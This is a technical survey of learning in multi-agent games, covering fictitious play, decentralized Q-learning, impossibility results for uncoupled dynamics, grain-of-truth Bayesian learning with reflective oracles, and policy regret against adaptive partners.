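Bowling (2003), in *Multiagent Learning in the Presence of Agents with Limitations*, objects that converging averages are a weak guarantee because a player can still do very badly at any moment. On a circle of radius 0.4, for example, the expected payoff swings between −0.32 and 0.32. In a game with several states, the value of a state would swing too, which would disrupt the estimates for the states that lead to it.

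### A cycle with three actions

Players who learn from the whole history of play can also cycle. In fictitious play, each player counts how often the other has chosen each action and plays the best response to those frequencies. This would be sensible against a fixed partner, whose past frequencies approach its true probabilities.

In 1964 Lloyd Shapley published a game in which fictitious play never settles. In one version, two players each choose 1, 2 or 3. The first player scores a point if the numbers match, and the second scores a point if its number is one lower than the first player's, with 3 counting as one lower than 1. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each number a third of the time.

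Suppose both players have mostly chosen 1. The second player does better by choosing 3, so it switches. Once 3 is the second player's most common choice, the first player switches to 3. The second player then moves to 2, the first eventually follows, and the pattern continues around the three numbers. Each stage lasts longer than the one before because a longer history takes more rounds to outweigh. In the long run, each stage is about 1.47 times as long as the previous one, so the frequencies never settle.

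The average payoffs don't match the equilibrium either. In every round of the cycle, one player or the other scores 1, so their average payoffs add up to 1, compared with 2/3 in equilibrium.

Whether ordinary Q-learning succeeds against another learner depends on the game. Arslan and Yüksel note that Q-learning behaves much like fictitious play in repeated games if the learners choose actions with higher estimates more often but still try the others. Like fictitious play, this form of Q-learning can oscillate persistently in Shapley's game. With two players, it converges in repeated zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, and in repeated games with a common payoff.

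### Two demands and the "win or learn fast" rule

In *Rational and Convergent Learning in Stochastic Games*, Bowling and Veloso require two things of a learning rule. It must be rational, meaning that it learns a best response to any partner whose policy settles, and convergent, meaning that the learner's own policy settles. No rule can be expected to converge against every possible partner, so they mostly require convergence in self-play, where both sides use the same rule.

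A learning rule that is both convergent and rational reaches an equilibrium in self-play, because convergence makes both policies settle and rationality makes each one a best response to the other.

Bowling finds that earlier algorithms generally meet only one of the demands. Q-learning is rational, but it learns to pick a single action in each state, so it can't settle in games like matching pennies, where every equilibrium requires randomising. Gradient learning can randomise, but its policy circles without settling. Minimax-Q calculates an equilibrium policy and plays it whatever the partner does. It converges in zero-sum games but isn't rational. In matching pennies, against a partner who shows heads 60% of the time, it would still show heads half the time and earn an average of zero per round, when it could earn 0.2.

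*Convergence of Gradient Dynamics with a Variable Learning Rate* (Bowling and Veloso, 2001) changes gradient learning to meet both demands. Under its "win or learn fast" rule, a player takes small steps while winning and large ones while losing. A player counts as winning if its current policy earns more against the partner's current policy than its equilibrium policy would.

In matching pennies, the equilibrium policy always earns zero on average, so the learner is winning when 4xy is positive and the partner is winning when it is negative. When x and y are both positive, the learner is winning and x rises away from equilibrium. When x is positive and y is negative, the learner is losing and x falls back towards zero. Each player therefore moves away from equilibrium slowly and returns quickly.

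Changing speeds turns the circle into an inward spiral. Let s be the slow speed and f the fast one. While the learner is winning, x changes at the rate 4sy and y at the rate −4fx, which keeps fx² + sy² constant. A quarter-turn that starts at x = 0 and y = r therefore ends at x = r√(s/f) and y = 0. The players then swap speeds, and the next quarter-turn multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √(s/f) again. A full turn multiplies it by (s/f)², which is a quarter if the slow speed is half the fast one. Players who start 0.4 from equilibrium are then 0.1 away after one turn and 0.025 away after two.

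The proof applies when two players with two actions each both use the rule and take infinitely small steps. For larger games, Bowling and Veloso developed a practical version and showed that it is rational, but only experiments support its convergence in self-play. *Multiagent learning using a variable learning rate* (Bowling and Veloso, 2002) reports tests of the approach on a range of games with several states. Bowling's thesis also reports tests on rock-paper-scissors, a simple soccer game on a grid and a three-player version of matching pennies.

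Neither demand specifies how well the learner should do against a partner that keeps adapting by some other rule, a case where even the meaning of a best response is debatable.

### Learning at two speeds

In a game with several states, an action's value depends on the rewards that follow it, which depend on both players' changing policies. In *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games*, Sayin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) deal with this by having each player quickly learn which action is best now and slowly revise its estimate of what each state is worth.

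Each player keeps a table q(s, a) for the value of its own actions and a table v(s) for the value of each state. It sees the state and its own rewards but not the partner's actions or rewards, and it doesn't have to know that it has a partner. In each round, it does the following:

1. It observes the new state and updates q for the previous state and action. The target is the reward it received plus γ times v for the new state.
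2. It chooses an action at random, giving higher probabilities to actions with higher q. A temperature parameter sets how strongly it favours them.
3. It moves v for the current state towards the average of q under its current action probabilities, using a smaller step size.

The update in step 1 also corrects for how often the player takes each action. An action the player chooses only 10% of the time gets a step size ten times the basic one, up to a maximum of 1, so on average all the entries for a state change at the same speed.

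If v hardly changes while q is learning, each state is like a one-state game that the players repeat with nearly fixed payoffs. The values in v still move, but the ratio of their drift to q's step size goes to zero. In zero-sum games of this kind, the partly random best responses in step 2 lead to an approximate equilibrium. The slow updates then move v towards the value of that equilibrium. Shapley's 1953 paper showed that replacing each state's value with the equilibrium value is a contraction in zero-sum games.

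The two players estimate v separately, so at first their estimates for a state may not add up to zero. The game defined by their estimates is then not exactly zero-sum. Sayin and colleagues prove that this discrepancy disappears in the long run.

If both players use the rule, and play can get from any state to any other, their state values converge to a neighbourhood of the equilibrium values. The lower the final temperature, the smaller the neighbourhood. For the values to converge exactly, the temperature must fall to zero and the game must keep returning to every state whatever the players do. The theorem also shows that a weighted average of each player's past policies approaches an equilibrium policy, but not that their current policies do.

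The rule also meets a version of the rationality requirement. If the partner settles on a policy that gives every action some probability, the learner's state values and average policy approach those of a best response. Neither result covers a partner that keeps learning by a different algorithm.

Convergence can be very slow. In their simulations, Sayin and colleagues used a step size of 1/n^0.9 for q and 1/n for v on the nth visit to a state. After a million visits, the step for v is still a quarter of the step for q. Under the cooling schedule in one of their examples, the temperature falls from 0.07 to only about 0.066 over those million visits. The estimates came close to the equilibrium values in their tests, which included a game with five states and three actions per player.

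*A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) bounds the number of samples a related rule needs. For an error of ε, this number grows as 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, which is the same rate as for Q-learning against a fixed partner. With a single state, it grows only as 1/ε. But part of the error comes from the randomness in the players' choices, and more samples don't remove it. As in the earlier work, both players have to follow the rule.

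Other researchers study last-iterate convergence, which means that the players' current policies converge. According to Sayin and colleagues, a 2021 method by Wei and others converges in this stronger sense at a known rate. But without a model of the game, the players must coordinate over several rounds for each update. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) studies this kind of convergence for players who learn only from the payoffs of the actions they take.

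### Holding policies still for long phases

The other repair stops the fixed point from moving while the players learn. Arslan and Yüksel divide time into long exploration phases, and every player keeps its policy fixed during each phase. Each player still learns within a phase, but its partner is fixed, so the ordinary theorem for Q-learning applies.

Each player starts with a policy that picks a single action in every state. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

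1. During a phase, the player follows its policy but takes a random action with a small probability. It updates its Q-learning estimates as usual.
2. At the end of the phase, it lists all the policies that are best according to its estimates, within a small tolerance.
3. If its current policy is on the list, it keeps it. Otherwise, it still keeps it with a fixed probability, which the paper calls inertia, and switches to a random policy from the list the rest of the time.
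4. It resets its estimates and starts the next phase.

The breakfast game shows why inertia is needed. Suppose the person puts out milk while the assistant makes tea. By the end of the phase, the person learns that lemon would be better, and the assistant learns that coffee would be better. If both switch, they get lemon with coffee, which is also worth nothing. Without inertia, they would switch back and forth forever. With inertia, if each switches with probability 1/2, there is a 50% chance that exactly one of them does, in which case they agree from the next phase on.

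The rule works in what Arslan and Yüksel call weakly acyclic games, where players can get from any pair of deterministic policies to an equilibrium by switching one at a time to a best response. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Games* (2021) describes them roughly as games in which best responses can't get trapped in an endless oscillation. Games with a common payoff belong to this class, because every switch raises both players' payoff and there are finitely many policies. Matching pennies doesn't, because its only equilibrium requires randomising.

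Arslan and Yüksel prove that if the phases are long enough, the players' policies form an equilibrium with a probability as close to 1 as desired in all sufficiently late phases. If the phases also grow at a suitable rate, the policies settle on one equilibrium with probability 1. The tolerance and the rate of random actions must be small enough for the game, which the players may not know in advance.

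The equilibrium they reach may not be the best one. In the breakfast example, the pair is equally likely to settle on milk with coffee, which happens if only the assistant switches, or on the worse equilibrium, lemon with tea, which happens if only the person switches. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (2019) points out that the earlier algorithms don't guarantee the best common outcome. It adds a memory of past performance and a random search through policies so that players with a common payoff can find that outcome.

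Phase-based learning makes the strong assumption that all players use the same kind of algorithm and start and end their phases together. If the assistant changes its policy halfway through the person's phase, the person's estimates mix data from two policies.

*Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2023) lets each player choose its own phase lengths, as long as the longest phase is no more than a fixed multiple of the shortest. The main change is a constant step size, which lets estimates recover quickly after the partner changes. With a constant step size of 0.1, the weight of an entry's old estimate falls below 1% after 44 more updates. With a step size of 1/n, where n is the number of updates so far, an entry that already has 1,000 updates would need another 99,000 to bring the weight of its old estimate down to 1%.

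Inertia also helps here by making it more likely that nobody changes policy for a while, which gives everyone's estimates time to catch up. In weakly acyclic games, the policies then form an equilibrium with high probability at every sufficiently late time, provided the step sizes are small and the phases are long relative to both the step sizes and the differences in phase length. A constant step size leaves some noise in the estimates forever, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that play settles with certainty.

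An assistance game also has a common payoff, but an assistant could not use these algorithms unchanged. The algorithms require each player to observe its own payoff after every round, and the assistant can't work out the payoff without knowing what the person wants.

### Recent results for wider classes of games

The two-speed rule of Sayin and colleagues is for zero-sum games, and the phase-based rules are mainly for games where the players' interests are broadly aligned. A player who can't tell which kind of game it is playing wouldn't know which rule to use. *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (2026) gives one rule that converges in both two-player zero-sum games and common-payoff games with any number of players. The players don't need a model of the game and don't see each other's actions. Each guarantee still assumes that everyone follows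 the rule.

Other work extends the guarantees to games that are close to having a common payoff. In a potential game, whenever one player changes its policy, its payoff changes by the same amount as a single function shared by all players. Players who improve their own payoffs therefore increase this function, much as they would increase a common payoff. In a Markov α-potential game, the two changes may differ by up to α, which is not a step size here.

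*High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026) proves bounds on the players' Nash regret in such games after a finite number of rounds. Nash regret measures how much a player could have gained during learning by switching policy alone. One of the paper's algorithms learns from a single game without restarts, using one sample per interaction. According to *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (2026), researchers have only recently obtained guarantees of this kind for α-potential games.

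*Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) reports a 2026 proof by Höfer and Soner for games in which the players' interests can differ in more general ways. The proof shows that players with continuous actions can converge while observing only the state and their own rewards, provided the game has a property called strong monotonicity. In a game with a single state, this means roughly that if all players follow their own payoff gradients from two different starting points, the two paths always draw closer together.

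Neither of the running examples has this property. In matching pennies, the two paths circle at a constant distance from each other. In the breakfast game, they can move apart, with one ending at milk and coffee and the other at lemon and tea. Gradient learning can still fail in general-sum games without such structure, and impossibility theorems limit what any simple rule could achieve across all of them.

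## Limits on what any learning rule can guarantee

The convergent rules described so far work only in particular kinds of game, and most of their guarantees assume that every player follows the same rule. Rules that adjust a player's policy step by step generally cannot reach an equilibrium in every game, unless the players search at random or accept something weaker than a Nash equilibrium. Players who try to predict each other can reach an equilibrium in principle, but the most general method known requires answers that no computer program can calculate exactly.

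### Rules that ignore the partner's payoffs

A learner usually knows its own payoffs and can watch what its partner does, but it can't see what the partner wants. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call a rule uncoupled if it respects this limit. Let x be the list of all players' current action probabilities, xⁱ the part that belongs to player i, and uⁱ player i's payoff function. An uncoupled rule has the form

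dxⁱ/dt = Fⁱ(x; uⁱ)

A learning rule is uncoupled if each player's change in policy may depend on everyone's current policy but not on anyone else's payoffs. Gradient learning is uncoupled, but a rule that moves all players straight towards the equilibrium is not, because finding the equilibrium requires knowing everyone's payoffs.

Hart and Mas-Colell prove that no uncoupled rule of this form is guaranteed to converge to a Nash equilibrium, even in games that have only one. Their proof doesn't assume that players try to raise their payoffs, so the obstacle is that players lack information about each other's payoffs, not that they use the information they have poorly.

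One version of their proof uses a three-player game that James Jordan introduced in 1993. The players sit in a circle and each shows heads or tails. Each earns 1 for differing from the next player and nothing for matching. In the only equilibrium, everyone shows heads half the time.

Now suppose the third player, whose next neighbour is the first, earns 1.5 instead of 1 for showing heads when the first player shows tails. In the new equilibrium, the first player shows heads 60% of the time, the only rate at which heads and tails earn the third player the same amount (1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 and 1 × 0.6 = 0.6). The other two still show heads half the time. The first player's equilibrium policy has changed, although its own payoffs have not.

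A convergent rule must leave the players' probabilities unchanged at the equilibrium. In the changed game, the first player must therefore stay at 60% when the others are at 50%. Under an uncoupled rule, the first player also stays at 60% in the original game, where 60% is not the equilibrium probability. The same argument applies to any probability near 50% and to each of the three players, so none of them corrects its own deviation while the others are at 50%.

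This makes the equilibrium unstable. Near it, a table of derivatives called the Jacobian matrix describes how each player's speed responds to a small change in each probability. The diagonal entries give each player's response to its own deviation, and they are all zero. Hart and Mas-Colell require small deviations to die out at an exponential rate, so every eigenvalue must have a negative real part. But the eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, which is zero, so their real parts can't all be negative.

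The "win or learn fast" rule converges in two-player, two-action games. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the rule isn't uncoupled. Each player has to know its own equilibrium policy, which in a game like matching pennies depends on the partner's payoffs.

The theorem shows only that every uncoupled rule fails in at least one game. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that uncoupled rules do converge in special classes, such as two-player zero-sum games, where a player can deduce the partner's payoffs from its own. The same is true of games where the players have a common payoff. An assistant that doesn't yet know what the person wants can't make this deduction, even if the two share a reward function. The theorem is also limited to smooth, deterministic rules that respond only to the current policies.

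### What random search and weaker goals allow

*Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) shows, however, that memory and randomness can make convergence possible. In games with a pure equilibrium, where each player chooses a single action, uncoupled players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can reach such an equilibrium with probability 1. For example, each player can repeat its action if the last two rounds were identical and the action was a best response, and otherwise choose at random. Once everyone has played the same pure equilibrium twice in a row, no player changes its action again.

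This blind search can be very slow. If ten players have two actions each and the game has one pure equilibrium, random draws hit it on average once every 1,024 rounds. The players need two hits in a row, which takes about a million rounds on average.

With more than three players, no uncoupled rule that uses only the last round and ignores the date reaches a pure equilibrium in every game that has one. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2026) shows that, when there are many players, a simple rule of this kind still works in nearly all games that have a pure equilibrium and in which no player is indifferent between two of its actions. Players switch to best responses, with the same kind of inertia as in the phase-based rules. This works whenever best responses can lead from every non-equilibrium outcome to every equilibrium, and the share of these games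 in which they can't shrinks exponentially with the number of players.

This result applies only to games with many players relative to the number of actions each has, so it doesn't cover a person with a single assistant. It also excludes games without a pure equilibrium, which make up about 37% of large random games. Johnston and colleagues give every game equal weight, although some rare kinds, such as potential games, matter a lot in practice. They expect the simple rule to take exponentially long to converge.

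Players can also aim for less than permanent convergence. Johnston and colleagues describe Peyton Young's trial-and-error learning, in which players see only their own actions and payoffs. In every game without ties that has a pure equilibrium, they can spend as large a share of the rounds as desired at such an equilibrium, but they keep leaving it because they never stop experimenting.

Another option is a weaker notion of equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a combination of actions at random and tells each player its own part, and no player can gain by doing something else. At breakfast, a coin toss could choose between milk with coffee and lemon with tea. Each side would do best to follow the coin, and both would earn 2.5 on average. Under some uncoupled rules, the long-run frequencies of play approach the set of correlated equilibria in every game, although the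 players' current policies may still cycle. Hart and Mas-Colell suggest, half seriously, a "Coordination Conservation Law", under which some coordination must be present either in the equilibrium concept or in the learning process.

### A game that defeats every continuous rule

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) prove in *Nash, Conley, and Computation* that even letting players use everyone's payoffs doesn't guarantee a strong form of convergence. Their theorem covers every deterministic, memoryless rule that moves players continuously from their current policies. The proof uses the following game, where each cell lists the row player's payoff first and the column player's second.

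| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Row 2** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **Row 3** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Six of the nine cells are pure equilibria. Written as (row, column), they form a cycle in which each step changes one player's action: (1,1), (1,3), (2,3), (2,2), (3,2), (3,1), and back to (1,1). Between neighbouring cells, one player can mix the two actions that differ while the other keeps its action fixed, and every such mixture is also an equilibrium. The equilibria therefore form a closed loop with six sides. The game is degenerate, meaning that the loop depends on exact ties between payoffs.

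Milionis and colleagues define convergence using chain recurrent points. A pair of policies is chain recurrent if play that starts there can return there with occasional jumps, however small the jumps must be. Every rest point is chain recurrent, and so is every point on the circles that gradient learners trace in matching pennies. They prove that, in the game they study, no learning rule makes the chain recurrent points exactly the same as the Nash equilibria.

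The proof uses the fact that the set of all policy pairs is a solid four-dimensional block with no hole, while the loop of equilibria surrounds a hole. A rule that converged in this sense would continuously shrink the whole block into a thin ring around the loop, which is impossible without tearing the block, just as one can't shrink a disc onto its rim without tearing it. So under any rule, either some starting points never lead to the loop, or play that starts on or very near the loop can move well away from it. Milionis and colleagues make the argument precise with the Conley index, an algebraic description of such shapes that accounts for their holes.

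The theorem also extends to approximate equilibria, in which no player could gain more than ε by switching. With payoffs scaled between 0 and 1, it holds for ε up to about 0.09. For a small enough fixed ε, it also holds in all games sufficiently close to this one, so the approximate version doesn't depend on exact ties.

However, a convergent rule exists for exact equilibria in nondegenerate games. It picks one equilibrium in advance and moves the players straight towards it, stopping if they reach another equilibrium on the way. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) point out in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that such a rule also reaches an equilibrium from every starting point in degenerate games.

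This doesn't contradict the theorem, because chain recurrence allows small jumps. In the game above, the rule leaves players where they are at every point on the loop, so tiny jumps can move them along it, away from the chosen equilibrium. One more jump takes them off the loop, and the rule then brings them back through policies that are not equilibria. Those policies are therefore chain recurrent. The theorem rules out a form of convergence that withstands such jumps, but not convergence in the ordinary sense.

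### The cost of computing each step

A rule that moves directly toward an equilibrium has to find the equilibrium first, which makes it a poor model of learning. Biggar and colleagues ask whether a convergent rule could be locally tractable, meaning that the time to compute one step grows at most polynomially with the size of the game. The number of steps is not limited.

Biggar and colleagues show that computing a step of the straight-line rule is as hard as finding an equilibrium. A single step from any point determines a line that passes through the chosen equilibrium, and they give a polynomial-time method for finding the equilibria on a given line. A fast way to compute the step would therefore give a fast way to find an equilibrium in any game. PPAD is the class of problems that reduce to finding a Nash equilibrium, and most computer scientists doubt that the whole class can be solved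 in polynomial time (P = PPAD).

A second kind of rule divides the policy space into regions and leads the players to a different equilibrium in each. If its steps were easy to compute for all nondegenerate games, fast randomised algorithms could solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check (NP = RP). A third result covers any convergent rule with a Lyapunov function, a measure of progress that changes in the same direction at every step until the players reach equilibrium. If both the step and the measure were easy to compute, finding an equilibrium would reduce to a form of local search (PPAD = CLS). Researchers doubt both equalities too.

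Biggar and colleagues conjecture that no locally tractable rule converges in every game unless P = PPAD, but this remains open. They show that the obvious proof method, querying a supposed rule at many points and working out an equilibrium from its outputs, can fail because some convergent rules give outputs that anyone could have computed without them. The results also concern how the computation required grows in large games, whereas the breakfast game is small enough that anyone can work out its three equilibria by hand.

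### Bayesian players and the grain of truth

A Bayesian player assigns prior probabilities to the policies its partner might follow. It updates them after every round and plays a best response to its current beliefs, taking future rounds into account. Like an uncoupled learner, it needs to know only its own payoffs, not its partner's. But it uses the whole history of play, so Hart and Mas-Colell's 2003 theorem doesn't apply.

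In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that such players can learn to play an equilibrium. Their theorem concerns a game that repeats forever, in which each player knows its own payoffs and sees everyone's actions. If each player's prior gives the others' actual policies some positive probability, however small (a "grain of truth"), play eventually comes as close as desired to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues add that the players don't have to know that the others are Bayesian (*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, 2025).

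A small grain is enough because evidence accumulates. Suppose a person thinks there is a 1% chance that the assistant always makes coffee and a 99% chance that it tosses a coin every morning to decide. If the assistant does always make coffee, each morning doubles the odds in favour of that policy. It becomes the more likely policy after 7 mornings, and its probability is above 99% after 14. In general, if the true policy has prior weight w, the expected total of the prediction errors over the whole game, measured on a standard logarithmic scale, is at most ln(1/w), or about 4.6 when w is 1%. Because this total is finite over infinitely many rounds, the errors must shrink towards zero.

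Once the predictions are accurate, a best response to them is nearly a best response to the partner's real policy. When this holds for every player, the players are close to an equilibrium. But they learn to predict only what happens along the path they take, and may stay wrong about how a partner would react to a move they never make. The theorem also doesn't determine which equilibrium they reach or provide a way to choose a prior that contains the truth.

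### Why it is hard to predict a predictor

The condition is easy to meet if the partner follows one of a few simple policies. But if the partner is also Bayesian, its policy is a best response to its own beliefs about the learner. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of policies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small class of strategies that works in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. It contains grim trigger and versions of it that start defecting in a set round even if the partner has always cooperated. After any defection, a partner from this class will never cooperate again, so the best response is to keep defecting. The only choice is when to defect first, and the class contains a strategy for every possible choice.

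The class no longer works if we add tit-for-tat. Take the earlier payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, with γ = 0.9, and suppose the learner assigns equal probability to its partner being tit-for-tat or a policy that cooperates once and then always defects. No policy in the enlarged class earns more than about 20.6 on average against these two partners.

The learner can earn about 20.9 by defecting, cooperating and defecting again in the first three rounds. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the third round and the other partner doesn't, so the learner knows whether to cooperate or defect from the fourth round on. This policy is outside the class, so if the partner holds the same beliefs and reasons the same way, it will follow a policy to which the learner gave no weight.

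Adding the missing policies one at a time doesn't solve the problem in general. Suppose the learner in matching pennies wins when the coins match and never randomises. A partner that predicts the learner's next move and shows the opposite wins every round. If the learner's prior gave this partner any weight, the learner would eventually predict it almost perfectly and start winning, which contradicts the fact that the partner always wins. A learner that never randomises therefore can't have a grain of truth about this partner, whose policy is the learner's own with heads and tails swapped.

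John Nachbar's theorem of 1997 generalises this difficulty. As Wyeth and colleagues restate it, in games of this kind no class of policies can meet four conditions at once:

- Players learn to predict one another.
- The class contains simple variations of its policies, such as the same policy with the actions renamed.
- For every randomised policy in the class, there is a deterministic one that always picks an action to which the randomised policy gives more than some fixed probability.
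- Every player always has a nearly best response in the class.

The theorem leaves room for classes that break one of these conditions.

Foster and Young reach a different impossibility result in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), for players who are unsure of each other's payoffs. Suppose chance adds a small amount, drawn from a continuous distribution, to each payoff in matching pennies. A rational player randomises only when two actions look exactly as good as each other, and such ties now have probability zero. If both players stop randomising and can predict each other, the one who is about to lose will switch, which makes the other's prediction wrong. Foster and Young conclude that, in some games, no learning rule lets perfectly rational players learn to predict each other. In many other games, prediction is still possible. For example, two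 people who have settled on milk with coffee can predict each other perfectly, even after tiny changes in the payoffs.

### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues solve the grain of truth problem by giving every player access to a reflective oracle. This is an imaginary device that answers questions about computer programs that use random numbers. Given a program, an input and a number p, the oracle must answer yes if the program outputs 1 with probability above p, and no if the probability is below p. If the two are equal, it may answer at random. The programs may consult the oracle too, so it has to answer questions about programs whose output depends on its own answers.

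A program could try to create a paradox by querying the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then doing the opposite. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and the answer would be wrong. Always answering no fails in the same way. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and in that case the oracle may answer at random.

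A player can use the oracle to choose between two actions. Let V(heads) and V(tails) be the expected values of the two actions under the player's beliefs, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The player writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

(V(heads) − V(tails) + 1) / 2

and asks whether this is greater than one half. If heads is better the oracle answers yes, and if tails is better it answers no. In a tie, the oracle may randomise. The players can therefore reach a randomised equilibrium even though none of them has any reason of its own to randomise.

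The class of policies that a program can follow with the oracle's help includes every ordinary computable policy. Leike and colleagues prove that it also includes best responses to beliefs about the whole class, so Bayesian players can give weight to each other's policies. Nachbar's theorem doesn't apply because some of the class's randomised policies lack the kind of deterministic counterpart that his third condition requires. Foster and Young's argument doesn't apply either, because it needs payoffs that vary by arbitrary real numbers, and the class allows only payoffs that programs with the oracle can compute.

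However, no program can compute a reflective oracle. Leike and colleagues prove that at least one is limit computable, which means that a program can print a series of guesses that converges to the right answers. The program starts with a few questions and rough answers, and tests the answers by running the programs that the questions are about for a limited time. It then adds more questions and greater precision, and backtracks whenever it finds a contradiction. Nobody can tell at any given time how close the guesses are to the right answers.

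The players must also use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for real people, though they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture. The theory therefore shows that mutual prediction is logically consistent, but it does not provide a practical learning algorithm.

Leike and Taylor, two of the three researchers behind the 2016 paper, also co-wrote the 2025 paper that corrects it. The earlier paper treated convergence in known repeated games as an immediate consequence of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. Wyeth and colleagues find that the earlier paper neither stated nor proved this result fully correctly. They supply the missing step by constructing a policy within the class that gives weight to every other policy in it. Each player can use this policy as its prior for the other players.

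Wyeth and colleagues also apply the method to an agent that predicts its own future actions instead of planning them. The agent's beliefs about itself must include the policy it will actually follow, which is another grain of truth problem. The researchers show that a shared oracle makes such beliefs possible, but they don't prove that the agent's behaviour becomes optimal.

### When the players don't know the game

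Kalai and Lehrer's players know their own payoffs. If they also have to learn the game, a grain of truth may not be enough, because a Bayesian player can be too cautious to explore.

Leike and colleagues give an example in matching pennies. The player who wins on a match repeats heads, heads, tails, while the other always shows heads. The first player therefore wins two thirds of the rounds and the second wins one third. Either could win every round by exploiting the other's pattern, but their priors assign a very high probability to receiving zero reward forever after any departure from their current policy. Neither player ever tests this belief, so neither discovers that it is false.

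Thompson sampling avoids this trap. The player draws one possible world at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that world were real, and then draws again. It therefore tries actions that a cautious Bayesian would avoid. Leike and colleagues prove that if all players use Thompson sampling with a shared reflective oracle, each player's probability of playing a nearly best response approaches 1. This holds in every computable game, even if the players don't know at first that anyone else exists.

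Two such players may still do badly together. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), points out that they need not learn to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because constant defection is also a Nash equilibrium. Which outcome they reach depends on their priors and on chance.

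## What counts as optimal against a partner that reacts

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, constant defection is an equilibrium because nothing earns more against a partner who will defect anyway. Tit-for-tat, however, cooperates in the first round and then copies the learner's last move. With the earlier payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, a learner that always defects against it for 100 rounds earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, a total of 104. If the partner's moves had been fixed at one cooperation followed by 99 defections, no strategy would have earned more, and cooperating throughout would have earned 3. But the partner defected only because the learner did. If the learner had always cooperated, it would have earned 300.

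### External regret and policy regret

Regret is how far a learner's total reward falls short of what the best alternative would have earned. The two main definitions differ in what they assume the partner would have done under that alternative.

To state them, we divide play into T episodes, each of which may be a single round or a longer game. Let πₜ be the learner's policy in episode t, μₜ the partner's policy, and V(π, μ) the learner's expected reward in an episode between them. External regret holds the partner's policies fixed:

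R(T) = max_π Σₜ [V(π, μₜ) − V(πₜ, μₜ)]

Policy regret also counts how the partner would have reacted. Let fₜ be the function that gives the partner's policy in episode t from the learner's policies so far, so that μₜ = fₜ(π₁, …, πₜ). Then

PR(T) = max_π Σₜ [V(π, fₜ(π, …, π)) − V(πₜ, μₜ)]

Only the first term has changed. It is now what the learner would have earned by using π from the start, against the partner that π would have produced. If the alternatives are to repeat a single move, the two measures rank the two ways of playing tit-for-tat in opposite orders:

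| Learner's play over 100 rounds | Total reward | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 104 | 0 | 196 |
| Always cooperate | 300 | 200 | 0 |

A plan that cooperates for 99 rounds and defects in the last would earn 302, so allowing such plans adds 2 to each policy regret.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) introduced the term "policy regret" in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*. They object that external regret compares the learner with an impossible situation, in which the partner reacts to one sequence of actions while the learner plays another. A learner can even get low external regret without learning to act well, by making its alternatives worse. If some action always leads the partner to make every option equally bad in the next round, a learner that keeps repeating that action has almost no external regret.

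Researchers usually call an algorithm "no-regret" if its average external regret per episode goes to zero. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* that two such learners must end up defecting on average in the prisoner's dilemma. Two tit-for-tat players earn three times as much per round, yet each player's external regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

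The two measures need not conflict if the partner reacts slowly. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, prove that two players with low external regret also have low policy regret if both use stable algorithms. An algorithm is stable if changing the last few moves it has seen barely changes what it does next. One example is multiplicative weights, which gradually shifts probability towards actions with higher past payoffs. Against such a partner, a few rounds of cooperation would bring almost no cooperation in return, so a learner that defects has little policy regret. Liu and colleagues object that assuming stability greatly limits how adaptive the partner can be. It excludes tit-for-tat, whose next move depends entirely on the last move it saw.

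### From a fixed partner to one that never forgets

Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, study policy regret in Markov games where each episode has a fixed number of steps. They classify partners by memory and stationarity. A partner has memory m if its policy depends only on the learner's last m policies, including the current one. It is stationary if it applies the same response rule in every episode.

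A partner with no memory and a fixed response rule uses the same policy in every episode. The game is then an ordinary MDP, and policy regret is the ordinary regret of a single-agent learner. A fixed partner is therefore an extreme case of an adaptive partner. The table omits constants, logarithmic factors and, in the rows with √T, the size of the game.

| Partner's memory | Partner's response rule | Policy regret after T episodes |
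|---|---|---|
| None | Fixed | √T |
| None | Changes arbitrarily between episodes | At least √(T(SA/L)^L) in the worst case |
| Last m policies | Fixed | At least T or the number of learner policies, whichever is smaller, in the worst case |
| Last m policies | Fixed, with similar responses to similar policies | √T |
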